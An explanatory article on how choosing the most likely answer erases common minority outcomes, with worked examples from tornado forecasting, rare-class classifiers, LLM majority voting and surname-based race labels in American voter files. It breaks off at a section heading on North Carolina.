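# How choosing only the most likely answer erases common minority outcomes

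## How a probability becomes a single answer

Many systems that classify, forecast or write text work in two steps. First, a model computes a probability for every possible answer. For example, it might give a probability of 0.7 that a photograph shows a cat, 0.2 that it shows a fox and 0.1 that it shows a dog. Then a procedure that statisticians call a decision rule turns those probabilities into an output. The usual rule is to output the answer with the highest probability. Programmers call this rule argmax, and a plainer name for it is "top choice".

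An outcome can be common across a population without being the most likely one in any single case. A system that outputs only the most likely outcome will never output it, even if every probability is exactly right. This happens in tornado forecasts, the race labels of American voter files, plant identification, machine translation and chatbots.

A single event either happens or does not, so checking whether a probability of 0.7 is right takes many cases. A model is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 30 per cent, 30 per cent turn out that way. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has a confidence of 0.7 in each of ten cases and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated for those cases.

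### Three groups and one missing outcome

Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 300 cases in three groups of 100, and the only information it has about each case is its group. In the first group, 55 cases turn out A and 45 turn out B. The second group has 55 C and 45 B, and the third has 55 D and 45 B. The model's probabilities equal these frequencies, so they are calibrated.

B is the most common outcome overall, with 135 of the 300 cases (45 per cent), against about 18 per cent each for A, C and D. Yet choosing the most likely answer gives A for every case in the first group, C for the second and D for the third, so B never appears. Sampling, which draws each output at random in proportion to its probability, brings B back but gets fewer individual cases right.

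| | A | C | D | B | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 55 | 55 | 55 | 135 | |
| Top choice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 165 of 300 |
| Sampling (on average) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 135 | 151.5 of 300 |
| Always answering B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 of 300 |

The last row shows what the top choice would output if the model had no information about groups. B is the most probable outcome, or mode, of the whole population but not of any group. So when the model receives the group, its right answers rise from 135 to 165, but its count of Bs falls from 300 to none. Both counts of B are far from the true count, which is 135 throughout.

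The switch is also abrupt. Raising B's share in the first group from 45 to 49 per cent doesn't change the output, but raising it to 51 per cent changes a hundred labels from A to B at once. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, treat this jump as a defect in its own right, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change the label.

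### Why accuracy favours the front-runner

The chance that a system's answer to a case is right equals the probability of that answer. Choosing the most likely answer in every case therefore gives the best chance of being right, which is 55 per cent in each of the three groups.

In the first group, sampling is less accurate than always choosing A. The system outputs A with probability 0.55, and the truth is A with probability 0.55, independently of the draw. It therefore outputs A correctly with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and B correctly with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so sampling is right 50.5 per cent of the time. In general, its accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum can never exceed the largest probability, because replacing one factor in each square with the largest probability never lowers the total and makes it equal to the largest probability.

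With two possible outcomes, sampling is less accurate than always choosing the more likely one by (2p − 1)(1 − p), where p is the larger probability. The loss is 4.5 percentage points when p is 55 per cent, peaks at 12.5 points when p is 75 per cent, and shrinks again as p approaches 100 per cent. People in guessing experiments often lose accuracy this way because they guess each outcome in proportion to how often they have seen it.

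The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the top choice by counting. Its example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The method is to count the males and females with each number of rings and choose the larger group. In the book's data, that means guessing "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. Many of the guesses are wrong because there are similar numbers of males and females at most ring counts, but no other rule based on rings makes fewer mistakes. The book calls this the minimum error rule.

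The general proof uses the fact that the error over a population is the average of the errors in single cases. Since the answer for one case doesn't restrict the answer for another, one can minimise the error of each case separately. The rule of choosing the most likely answer doesn't account for how many times each answer is chosen in total, because its only goal is to maximise the share of right answers.

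### Where B goes missing

The model's probabilities for B still add up to 300 × 0.45 = 135, the true number of Bs. The same holds for any model whose probabilities for B are calibrated. Among the cases that such a model puts at 0.3, 30% are B, and among those at 0.45, 45% are. Multiplying each probability by its number of cases therefore gives the number of Bs at that level, and adding the results gives the total. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) states more formally that the average probability a calibrated model gives a class equals the true share of that class.

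The loss occurs in the next step, when a system turns probabilities into labels. A common way to count is to assign a label whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, then tally the labels. As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out, this treats every probability above the threshold as 1 and every probability below it as 0. In the three groups, choosing the most likely answer rounds B's 0.45 down to zero 300 times.

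Adding up a model's probabilities recovers B's total only if the model is calibrated for B itself. Lane distinguishes calibration of the top answer alone, which researchers check most often, from calibration of each answer separately and from calibration of the whole list of probabilities at once. A model could give A, C and D their correct 55 per cent but put the other 45 per cent on an outcome E that never occurs. Its top answers would be right 55 per cent of the time, as it predicts, so it would pass the most common check. But its probabilities would add up to 135 Es and no Bs.

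*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares labels with probabilities on real text. Its classifier gives each sentence from a news article or party manifesto a probability for each of 19 human values, such as security or achievement. The reference totals come from 14,569 test sentences that experts labelled by hand. Counting a value as present when its probability reached 0.5, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as taking the top choice, found 39 per cent too few mentions of values. Averaging the raw probabilities found 14 per cent too many. The probabilities looked well calibrated by the usual measure, but each value appears on average in only about 3 per cent of sentences, so small errors add up to a noticeable share of the total. After Yeste and Rosso recalibrated the probabilities on separate labelled sentences, the averages gave the right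 total.

That success depended on test sentences that resembled the ones used for recalibration, and it did not extend to comparisons between manifestos and news. The differences between them in the calibrated averages were about two thirds as large as in the expert labels. Yeste and Rosso explain that the classifier judges every sentence by its wording alone. When a value is more frequent in manifestos for some reason that the wording doesn't reveal, the calibrated averages come out too low for manifestos and too high for news. Calibration over a whole population does not guarantee calibration within each part. The three-group example has both because its numbers were chosen that way.

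### What better information changes

Suppose a further clue splits each group of 100 into halves. B has a probability of 80 per cent in one half and 10 per cent in the other, so the average is still 45 per cent. With this clue, choosing the most likely answer outputs B again, in 150 cases, slightly more than the 135 where B is correct. It gets 255 of the 300 cases right.

Suppose a weak clue raises B's probability from 45 to 49 per cent in half of each group and lowers it to 41 per cent in the other half. These probabilities carry more information than the original 45 per cent, but B is still not the most likely outcome in any case, so it is never chosen. More information helps B only if it makes B the most likely outcome in some cases. A perfect clue gives every outcome a probability of 0 or 1, so the labels and totals are both exact.

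Dong and colleagues simulated the range between these extremes. They used six outcomes, with the most common making up half of all cases and the two rarest making up one in 32 each, and varied how informative the clues were. When the clues were least informative, the minority outcomes never appeared in the output. The distortion shrank as the clues improved. They also proved an upper limit on the distortion that depends on the model's average error. Common minority outcomes are therefore most at risk of being erased when prediction is hard, which is also when users have the least reason to trust any single label.

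### When the loss matters

Discarding the less likely answers harms nobody when each case has one right answer, the cases are independent and no one uses the totals. A machine that reads postcodes meets these conditions because each letter goes to its own address and nobody needs a count of the sevens it read.

Choosing the top answer also suits language models that solve problems with one correct answer. A common method samples many attempts from the model and takes a vote, keeping the most frequent answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, for two such problems, the chance that at least one attempt is right rises to one as the number of attempts grows. The vote, however, becomes certain to pick the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. That answer need not have a majority. In one set of problems, the correct answer was the most common on 45 per cent of them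 but had a majority on only 20 per cent, because the wrong answers were scattered.

Voting also almost never outputs B, even though a single sampled answer sometimes would be B. If a system draws a thousand answers for a case in the first group and outputs the most common one, that output is A more than 99 times in 100.

The loss starts to matter when someone counts the labels, for instance to estimate the size of a minority, or when one person receives many outputs together. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) predicts a sequence of a person's future actions and reports that taking the top choice at every step often makes the predictions collapse to the most common category. Sampling reduced the problem. For another model, the same study multiplies each probability by the length of the sequence and then assigns whole slots by Hamilton's method, a procedure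 for apportioning seats in a legislature. With twelve slots and a 55 to 45 split between A and B, the exact shares are 6.6 and 5.4, which become seven As and five Bs.

Once the totals matter, the case-by-case proof no longer applies, because the answer for one case affects the best answer for another. In the weak-clue example, we can choose the labels as a batch. If, in each group, we give the label B to 45 of the 50 cases where B has a 49 per cent probability, and give every other case its most likely label, the totals match the truth exactly and the expected number of right answers falls only from 165 to about 162. Sampling matches the totals only on average and gets about 152 right.

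Choosing the labels of a whole batch together in this way is called joint assignment. Dong and colleagues prove that it has an advantage when a model's probabilities are as good as the available information allows. They score each rule on accuracy and on distributional fit, which is how closely each label's share of the outputs matches its share of a reference population. For every rule that decides each case alone, except always picking the most likely label, some joint rule does better on the two measures taken together.

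Another reason not to choose the most likely answer, even for a single case, is that some mistakes are worse than others. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a signal is present once in a million cases, a false alarm loses 100 and a correct detection gains 1,000,000. The best rule is then to answer "yes" as soon as the probability of a signal passes roughly one in ten thousand. A 50 per cent threshold is best only when all mistakes are equally bad.

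### Two effects that look similar

A model may underestimate the probability of the minority outcome. If the model in the three-group example gave B 30 per cent instead of 45, and gave each group's most likely outcome 70, choosing the most likely answer would produce exactly the same labels. But the probabilities for B would sum to 90, when the true total is 135. The model causes that shortfall, and the decision rule causes the remaining drop from 90 to zero labels. Dong and colleagues apply this subtraction to voter records, where both errors occur. Either error can contribute to bias amplification, in which a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data.

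When a classifier rarely outputs a rare class, developers often rebalance its training data by discarding common cases, repeating rare ones or generating artificial ones with a technique called SMOTE. This is the wrong repair if the probabilities were already accurate, because a model trained on balanced data learns a false base rate and gives the rare class probabilities that are too high. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence on rebalancing. In tests with logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, rebalancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

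Geometry can also produce a similar effect. The final layer of a language or translation model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. It scores a word by multiplying that vector with another one that represents the text so far. A translation model may have 30,000 words and only about 1,000 numbers in each vector, so the space is crowded. If four words were points on a flat sheet, with the fourth inside the triangle formed by the other three, the score for any given text would change evenly across the sheet and be highest at one of the triangle's corners, so the fourth word could never come first.

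In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for such unselectable words by checking whether any input to the final layer could give each word the highest score. None of the seven language models had any, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. The affected items were rare and noisy, many of them single characters, and the researchers do not expect them to affect translation quality. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a narrow final layer restricts the full set of probabilities a model can express but not the top probability it can reach. In principle, then, it does not affect greedy decoding, which writes text by taking the most probable next word at every step. Other models with equally narrow layers had no unselectable words, so the problem in the 13 translation models came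 from the arrangement of vectors that training produced.

One more informative clue could make outcome B the most likely answer, whereas no input can make an unselectable word the most likely.

### Four remedies

Each of these changes the decision rule and leaves the model alone.

- Move the threshold, so that B needs a lower probability to win; in the three-group example, where B always stands at 45 per cent, this produces either no Bs or 300.
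- Sample, which restores B's share on average and costs accuracy in single cases.
- Assign labels jointly, which needs a whole batch of cases and a target for the totals that deserves trust.
- Output a set of answers, such as "A or B", and leave the final choice to whoever receives it.

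## Tornado forecasts and the 50 per cent threshold

### Finley's forecasts of 1884

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he stated whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, traces the dispute that followed and pools Finley's results into one table.

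| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by the share of forecasts that came true, which was 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent.

Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert, a government geologist, replied in the same journal that anyone could do better without studying the weather. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2 per cent. Compared with that rule, Finley was right 28 more times, when he forecast a tornado and one came, but wrong 72 more times, when he forecast a tornado and none came.

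Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the 2,680 occasions when Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred. It is the number of correct tornado forecasts divided by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both. Finley scores 28 out of 123, or 0.228, and someone who always forecasts "no tornado" scores zero. Gilbert then corrected for lucky hits. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect about 1.8 hits, and subtracting these from both 28 and 123 lowers Finley's score to 0.216.

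The first of these scores is now called the "critical success index", and Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* applies it to Canada's tornado warnings.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score that same year. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (55 per cent) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley raised a false alarm (2.6 per cent), which gives 0.523. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected to averaging over two such different kinds of forecast. In his view, correcting the average for luck only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

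### Why the top choice never forecasts a tornado

Finley forecast only "tornado" or "no tornado". The table shows that a tornado came on 28 per cent of the occasions when he forecast one and on 0.9 per cent of the others. If he had published those two figures as probabilities, they would have been calibrated for that spring. They would also have been informative, since a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one as when he did not.

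Choosing the most likely answer to a yes-or-no question means applying a threshold of 50 per cent, which discards all of this information. Neither 28 per cent nor 0.9 per cent reaches that threshold, so the output is "no tornado" all 2,803 times. This is the same rule that Gilbert used to criticise Finley's forecasts, and it is right 98.2 per cent of the time but misses all 51 tornadoes.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

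The 50 per cent threshold treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. Nichols, another writer in the dispute, rejected this assumption in 1890. He argued that a probability too low for an ordinary forecast might be high enough to justify a tornado warning, because "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability involved".

A short calculation turns this into a formula. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability of a tornado. A warning does harm only if no tornado comes, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent does harm only if a tornado does come, so its expected cost is p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

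p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for forecasting a tornado is 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. In other settings the threshold can be above 50 per cent. Some analysts of American voter files assign a race label only when its probability passes 80 per cent, which is the right threshold if a wrong label is four times as bad as withholding a correct one.

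In this formula, M is only the loss that a warning would have prevented, because a tornado destroys a house whether or not the family is in the cellar. F includes lost time and lost trust. Nichols worried that forecasts that failed too often would discredit the service.

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20, Finley's forecasts have a total loss of 532, with 72 from false alarms and 460 from the 23 misses. Never warning has a loss of 1,020 and always warning has a loss of 2,752. His forecasts beat both rules as long as a miss is between about 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range it is better never to warn, and above it, always to warn. Gilbert showed that the forecasts were less accurate than never warning, but they were still useful over this wide range.

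### Tornado warnings today

The US National Weather Service now gives both probabilities and yes-or-no warnings. Its Storm Prediction Center publishes daily maps of the probability that a tornado will occur within 25 miles of each point. The lowest contour is 2 per cent, and the probability rarely reaches 50 per cent even on dangerous days, so a map showing only the more likely outcome at each point would nearly always be blank.

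The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains that the centre later issues a "watch" when conditions favour several tornadoes or a single intense one, and that local forecast offices issue a "warning" when someone sees a tornado or radar indicates one. A watch typically lasts six to eight hours.

Tornado warnings are yes-or-no decisions, and most are false alarms. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the official goal is to detect at least 72 per cent of tornadoes while keeping false alarms to no more than 71 per cent of warnings. The service met the false-alarm goal in nine of the 12 years to 2022 and never met the detection goal. NOAA's public data set *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* includes yearly detection rates of 57 to 64 per cent from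 2008 to 2019.

Finley's detection rate of 55 per cent and false-alarm rate of 72 per cent are close to these figures, but his task was easier. His forecast was correct if a tornado touched down anywhere in a large district within eight hours, whereas a modern warning covers the likely path of one storm. The service also counts detection by the minute, so if it issues a warning halfway along a tornado's path, the tornado counts as half detected.

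The false-alarm goal implies an upper limit on the threshold that forecasters use. If 71 per cent of warnings are false, the storms that get a warning have on average a 29 per cent chance of producing a tornado, so the threshold must be 29 per cent or lower. A threshold of 29 per cent would mean that forecasters treat a miss as about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a lower threshold would mean that they treat it as even worse.

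Lowering the threshold for issuing a warning reduces missed tornadoes but increases false alarms. When the National Weather Service missed its false-alarm target for 2005, it explained that better detection with existing technology brings more false alarms. It added that, according to surveys, emergency managers and the media found this "tolerable" in return for earlier and more accurate warnings. That year, when warnings still covered whole counties, forecasters detected 75 per cent of tornadoes and 77 per cent of warnings were false, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006).

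The threshold for issuing warnings seems to have risen after the spring of 2011, when tornadoes struck Joplin, Missouri, and other parts of the country. Detection rates and lead times fell, and the false-alarm rate also fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before warning. The pattern fits that explanation, because a higher threshold reduces both detections and false alarms, whereas a loss of skill would tend to reduce detections without reducing false alarms.

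Forecasters' skill may also have declined. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026) describes radar signs of tornado debris in New Mexico in October 2026 for which the National Weather Service had issued no warning. Gerard, a former government meteorologist, blames years of declining attention to training and proposes that specialists issue such warnings instead of 122 general-purpose offices. A new threshold would not fix this, because it cannot improve the underlying probabilities.

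Better tornado probabilities are on the way, but someone will still have to choose a threshold. In 2025 the weather service began demonstrating the Warn-on-Forecast System, which uses computer models to predict individual storms and has given up to two hours' notice of tornadoes, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026). A student project in Oklahoma, NWC REU (2025), compared several tools with the warnings of 2018 and recommended a threshold of 30 to 40 per cent on TORP, an algorithm that estimates the probability of a tornado. If TORP's probabilities are calibrated, forecasters who use that range are treating a miss as only 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This seems low for tornadoes, although forecasters also have other evidence to go on.

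### Rare classes and rebalanced training data

Finley's problem arises whenever people use machine-learning classifiers to detect something rare, such as a cancer or a flood. In *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) argue that the 50 per cent threshold explains much of what researchers have long taken as evidence that the models themselves are biased towards the common class.

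Phelps and colleagues point to a simulation of a million cases in which the event's probability averages about 0.22 per cent and never exceeds 6 per cent. Even a model that gave the exact probability for every case would label all million "no event" at a threshold of 50 per cent. An influential 2002 study by Japkowicz and Stephen reported that decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, neglect the rare class. The study did not state its threshold, which Phelps and colleagues assume was the usual 50 per cent. They also criticise later work for calling the estimated probabilities of rare events unreliable mainly because they were small, when the true probabilities may have been just as small.

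The common remedy, rebalancing the training data, inflates the probabilities of the rare class. If the developer keeps only a fraction b of the common cases, a well-fitted model's odds for the rare class (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not) grow by a factor of 1/b.

In the simulated example, balancing the classes means keeping about one common case in 450. The model then gives an average case, whose true probability is 0.22 per cent, a probability of 50 per cent, and it gives a case with a true probability of 6 per cent about 97 per cent. A doctor who told a patient with a 6 per cent risk that it was 97 per cent would be badly wrong.

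Rebalancing appears to work because it does change the labels. The balanced model predicts "yes" above 50 per cent, which corresponds to a true probability above 0.22 per cent. Training on balanced data and keeping the usual threshold therefore amounts to lowering the threshold to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. By the cost formula, this treats a miss as about 450 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure follows only from how rare the event is, whereas moving the threshold directly lets the user choose it.

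In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh and co-authors showed that rebalancing the classes made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. When Phelps and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they knew of no study in which a model still ignored the rare class once the decision threshold suited the data.

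Rebalancing is still useful when a data set is too large to train on in full. The developer can discard some of the common cases, then correct the distortion by multiplying the model's odds by b. In the example, this correction lowers the probability from 97 per cent back to 6 per cent.

### The threshold that maximises the F1 score

A model can score high accuracy by ignoring a rare class, so many researchers report the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of "yes" labels that are right, with recall, the share of real events that get a "yes". The score equals twice the number of correct "yes" labels, divided by the sum of "yes" labels and real events. Finley's forecasts have an F1 score of (2 × 28) / (100 + 51), or 0.37.

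F1 uses the same three counts as Gilbert's first score, from 1884 (hits, false alarms and misses), and the two scores always rank any two forecasters in the same order.

Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy showed in 2014 that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 score the model can reach. Suppose a forecaster has an F1 score of S and is considering one more "yes", for a case with probability p. The extra "yes" adds 2p on average to F1's numerator and exactly 1 to its denominator, so the score rises if 2p is greater than S, or p is greater than S/2. The forecaster should keep adding "yes" forecasts, starting with the most probable case, until the next case's probability is below half the current score.

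Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximises it is never above 50 per cent. For Finley's two groups it is about 18.5 per cent, so the 28 per cent group gets a tornado forecast and the other group doesn't.

The rule gives odd results when a model has little information. A model with no information about individual cases gives each one the base rate, and predicting "yes" every time then produces the highest F1 score. Always forecasting a tornado in 1884 would have scored only 0.04, but never forecasting one would have scored zero.

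The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on how good the model is. A forecaster whose best F1 score is 0.37 maximises it by warning at 18.5 per cent, which treats a miss as 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. One whose best score is 0.8 does so by warning at 40 per cent, which treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad. Yet the harm from a missed tornado doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill. F1 can be a reasonable way to compare models, but the threshold that maximises it is not necessarily the right one for issuing warnings.

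Peirce's score also has a best threshold, the base rate of 1.8 per cent. Warning of a tornado in a case with probability p adds p/51 to the share of tornadoes caught and (1 − p)/2,752 to the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm. The first increase is larger whenever p is above the base rate, so maximising Peirce's score has the same effect as rebalancing the training data.

| Goal | Best threshold for Finley's forecasts | False alarms that one miss counts for |
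|---|---|---|
| Most right answers (the top choice) | 50% | 1 |
| Highest F1 score, or Gilbert's first score | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss is 20 times as bad | 4.8% | 20 |
| Highest Peirce score, or balanced training data | 1.8% | 54 |

The last three thresholds all lie between 0.9 and 28 per cent, so they all reproduce Finley's own forecasts.

### Decision trees that overpredict the rare class

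A well-chosen threshold works only if the probabilities are right, and some models overstate the rare class even without rebalancing. Phelps and colleagues study decision trees that keep splitting the training data until every final group contains only one class. A random forest usually averages many such trees. In an earlier simulation by the same group, these trees tended to predict too many cases of the rare class, in some settings by over 10 per cent.

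The simplest example the paper analyses shows part of the reason. It has 100 training cases, only one of them positive, and predictors that are pure noise. Along any one predictor, the tree cuts halfway between the positive case and its neighbour on each side and labels everything between the cuts "positive". On average, that strip covers about 1 per cent of the range. If the positive case has the lowest or highest value, however, it has a neighbour on only one side, so the strip extends to the edge of the range and is about 50 per cent wider.

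With a single predictor this averages out to exactly 1 per cent, the true share. With several predictors, the tree splits on one where the positive case is at the end, if there is one, because a single cut then separates it perfectly. This selects the wider strips. With ten noise predictors, a tree that makes all its cuts on the chosen one would label about 1.08 per cent of new cases positive, 8 per cent more than the true share.

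Phelps and colleagues find that when a single predictor fully determines the outcome, the learned cut can favour either class, depending on where the true boundary lies. They recommend limiting the depth of the trees, pruning them or recalibrating their output. Rebalancing the training data of a tree that already overpredicts the rare class would make it overpredict that class even more.

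## Race labels in American voter files

A race label has five or six possible values, unlike a tornado forecast, which has two and whose best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Campaigns and researchers often count race labels, so the totals matter as well as each person's label.

Only six American states record voters' race in their voter files: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) studies these six. In other states, analysts infer race from a voter's name and address.

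### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, introduced it for health insurers, which often did not know their members' race and so could not look for disparities in care. The method starts with a census table of the racial make-up of each surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for a person with surname s who lives in area g:

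P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of people of race r in the country who live in area g.

In the 2010 census table, which the website NameCensus reproduces, 59 per cent of people called Johnson are white and 35 per cent are Black. Suppose a Johnson lives on a block with 80 white and 20 Black residents, in a country with roughly 200 million white and 40 million Black people. The block then houses 0.4 of every million white Americans and 0.5 of every million Black Americans. If we leave out other groups, multiplying each surname share by the matching block figure gives 0.59 × 0.4 = 0.236 for white and 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 for Black. The probability that this Johnson is Black is 0.175 / (0.236 + 0.175), or 43 per cent.

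Choosing the most likely race therefore labels every Johnson on the block white. If 30 of the 100 residents were Black instead of 20, the probability that a Johnson there is Black would be 56 per cent, and every Johnson would be labelled Black.

A similar loss occurs when surname is the only clue. Smith, Johnson, Williams and Brown are the four most common surnames in the country, and about 2.5 million of the 7.4 million people who have them are Black. Choosing the most likely race for each surname would label every Smith, Johnson and Brown white. It would label every Williams Black, because 48 per cent of them are Black and 46 per cent white. That would produce 1.6 million Black labels, over a third too few, and about 744,000 of them would go to white people.

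BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. When a rare surname is missing from the census table, the estimate depends entirely on the area, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). The latest table covers 156,621 surnames, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*. BISG is mainly an American method because few other countries publish a similar table, as *ℓBISG* (2026) explains.

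### Who uses the estimates

American law often requires fair treatment but restricts the data needed to check for it. Car lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must check those lenders for discrimination, so it used names and addresses to estimate race, as it explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. Greengard and Gelman list other uses of this method, called BISG. A $98 million settlement with the lender Ally Financial relied partly on it, Meta built on it to reduce racial bias in ad delivery, and a federal appeals court upheld its use in voting-rights cases. According to Xin and colleagues, Colorado's draft insurance rules and a New York guidance letter also provide for using inferred race to test for discrimination. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*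 (2026), a study of Los Angeles, uses BISG because California does not ask voters their race.

Some of these users keep the probabilities. Others, such as a campaign deciding which voters get which leaflet, want one label per person.

### The missing Black voters of North Carolina

Dong and colleagues examined TargetSmart's commercial voter file, which covers 261.5 million people in all 50 states and Washington, DC. The file gives each person a probability for each of five groups and a single race label. The researchers confirmed that the label is the person's most likely group, except for about 3 per cent of people whom the company left "uncoded". They assigned those people their most likely group too.

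The researchers checked the labels against the registrations of 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated one of the five groups. Of these voters, 1,447,516 had registered as Black, but only about 1.04 million were labelled "Black", 28.2 per cent fewer. The abstract gives this figure in "points", but it is a percentage of the voters registered as Black. The Black share of all 6.4 million voters was 22.7 per cent by registration and 16.3 per cent by label, a difference of 6.4 percentage points.

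The probabilities for "Black" add up to about 1.21 million. This total leaves out about 236,000 Black voters, or 16.3 per cent of the group, because the probabilities are too low. Labelling each voter with only the most likely race removes another 172,000, or 11.9 per cent. Dong and colleagues call this second loss "argmax bias", a term from research on Twitter's automatic photo cropping.

| Group | Share of voters | Error in summed probabilities | Error in labels |
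|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.4% | +4% | +10% |
| Black | 22.7% | −16% | −28% |
| Hispanic | 3.5% | +2% | −15% |
| Asian | 1.6% | +11% | −20% |
| Native American | 0.8% | +64% | −33% |

Adding up the probabilities overcounts Native American voters by 64 per cent, but counting the labels undercounts them by a third, because the group is so small that it is seldom the most likely answer for anyone. Better probabilities alone would probably make the undercount worse, because they would lower the total and choosing the most likely label would still reduce it further.

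Error rates are highest for mixed or residual categories. *STRATA* (2025) reports that in Florida, BISG labelled 85 per cent of voters correctly but mislabelled 99 per cent of those whose race was "Other".

Most states do not record voters' self-reported race, so Dong and colleagues compared the labels there with the summed probabilities. Choosing the most likely race lowered the count of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, and the loss tended to grow with the size of the white majority. The count rose in Hawaii, New Mexico and Washington, DC. Asian voters are the largest group in Hawaii and Black voters are the largest in Washington, DC, and the top choice overcounted that group in each place. The rule favours whichever group is largest locally, which in most of the United States is white people.

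### Assigning labels jointly: five invented voters

Suppose five voters are each either Black or white, with these probabilities:

| Voter | Probability of being Black | Top choice | Joint assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Black | Black |
| 2 | 0.48 | White | Black |
| 3 | 0.45 | White | White |
| 4 | 0.12 | White | White |
| 5 | 0.05 | White | White |
| Total | 2.00 | 1 Black | 2 Black |
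| Expected right labels | | 3.80 | 3.76 |

The five voters' probabilities of being Black add up to two, so the target is two Black voters and three white ones. Choosing the most likely label for each voter gives only one Black label, so one label has to change from white to Black. Each change lowers the expected number of correct labels by the probability of white minus the probability of Black, which is 0.04 for voter 2, 0.10 for voter 3, 0.76 for voter 4 and 0.90 for voter 5. Changing voter 2's label therefore meets the target with the smallest loss. Sampling would also give two Black labels on average, but only 3.52 correct labels.

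Dong and colleagues write the general problem as a score to maximise:

γ × (average probability of the chosen labels) − (1 − γ) × (gap between the labels' shares and the target shares)

The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares across all groups, so a gap of zero means the two distributions match exactly. The user chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much individual accuracy matters compared with the totals.

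In the example, the top choice has an average probability of 0.76 and a gap of 0.4, because the Black share is 0.2 too low and the white share 0.2 too high. Joint assignment has an average probability of 0.752 and no gap. With γ at 0.9, the top choice scores 0.644 and joint assignment scores 0.677. The top choice scores higher only if γ is above about 0.98, which puts almost all the weight on individual labels.

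With five groups, changing one voter's label can make it worthwhile to change another's, so all the labels have to be chosen together. If the totals must match exactly, this is the same problem as matching workers to a fixed number of jobs, which can be solved efficiently. Dong and colleagues solved it in batches of about 10,000 voters. They also trained a simple classifier on one solved batch, and about 99 per cent of its labels agreed with the exact solution.

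### Accuracy and distributional fit in North Carolina

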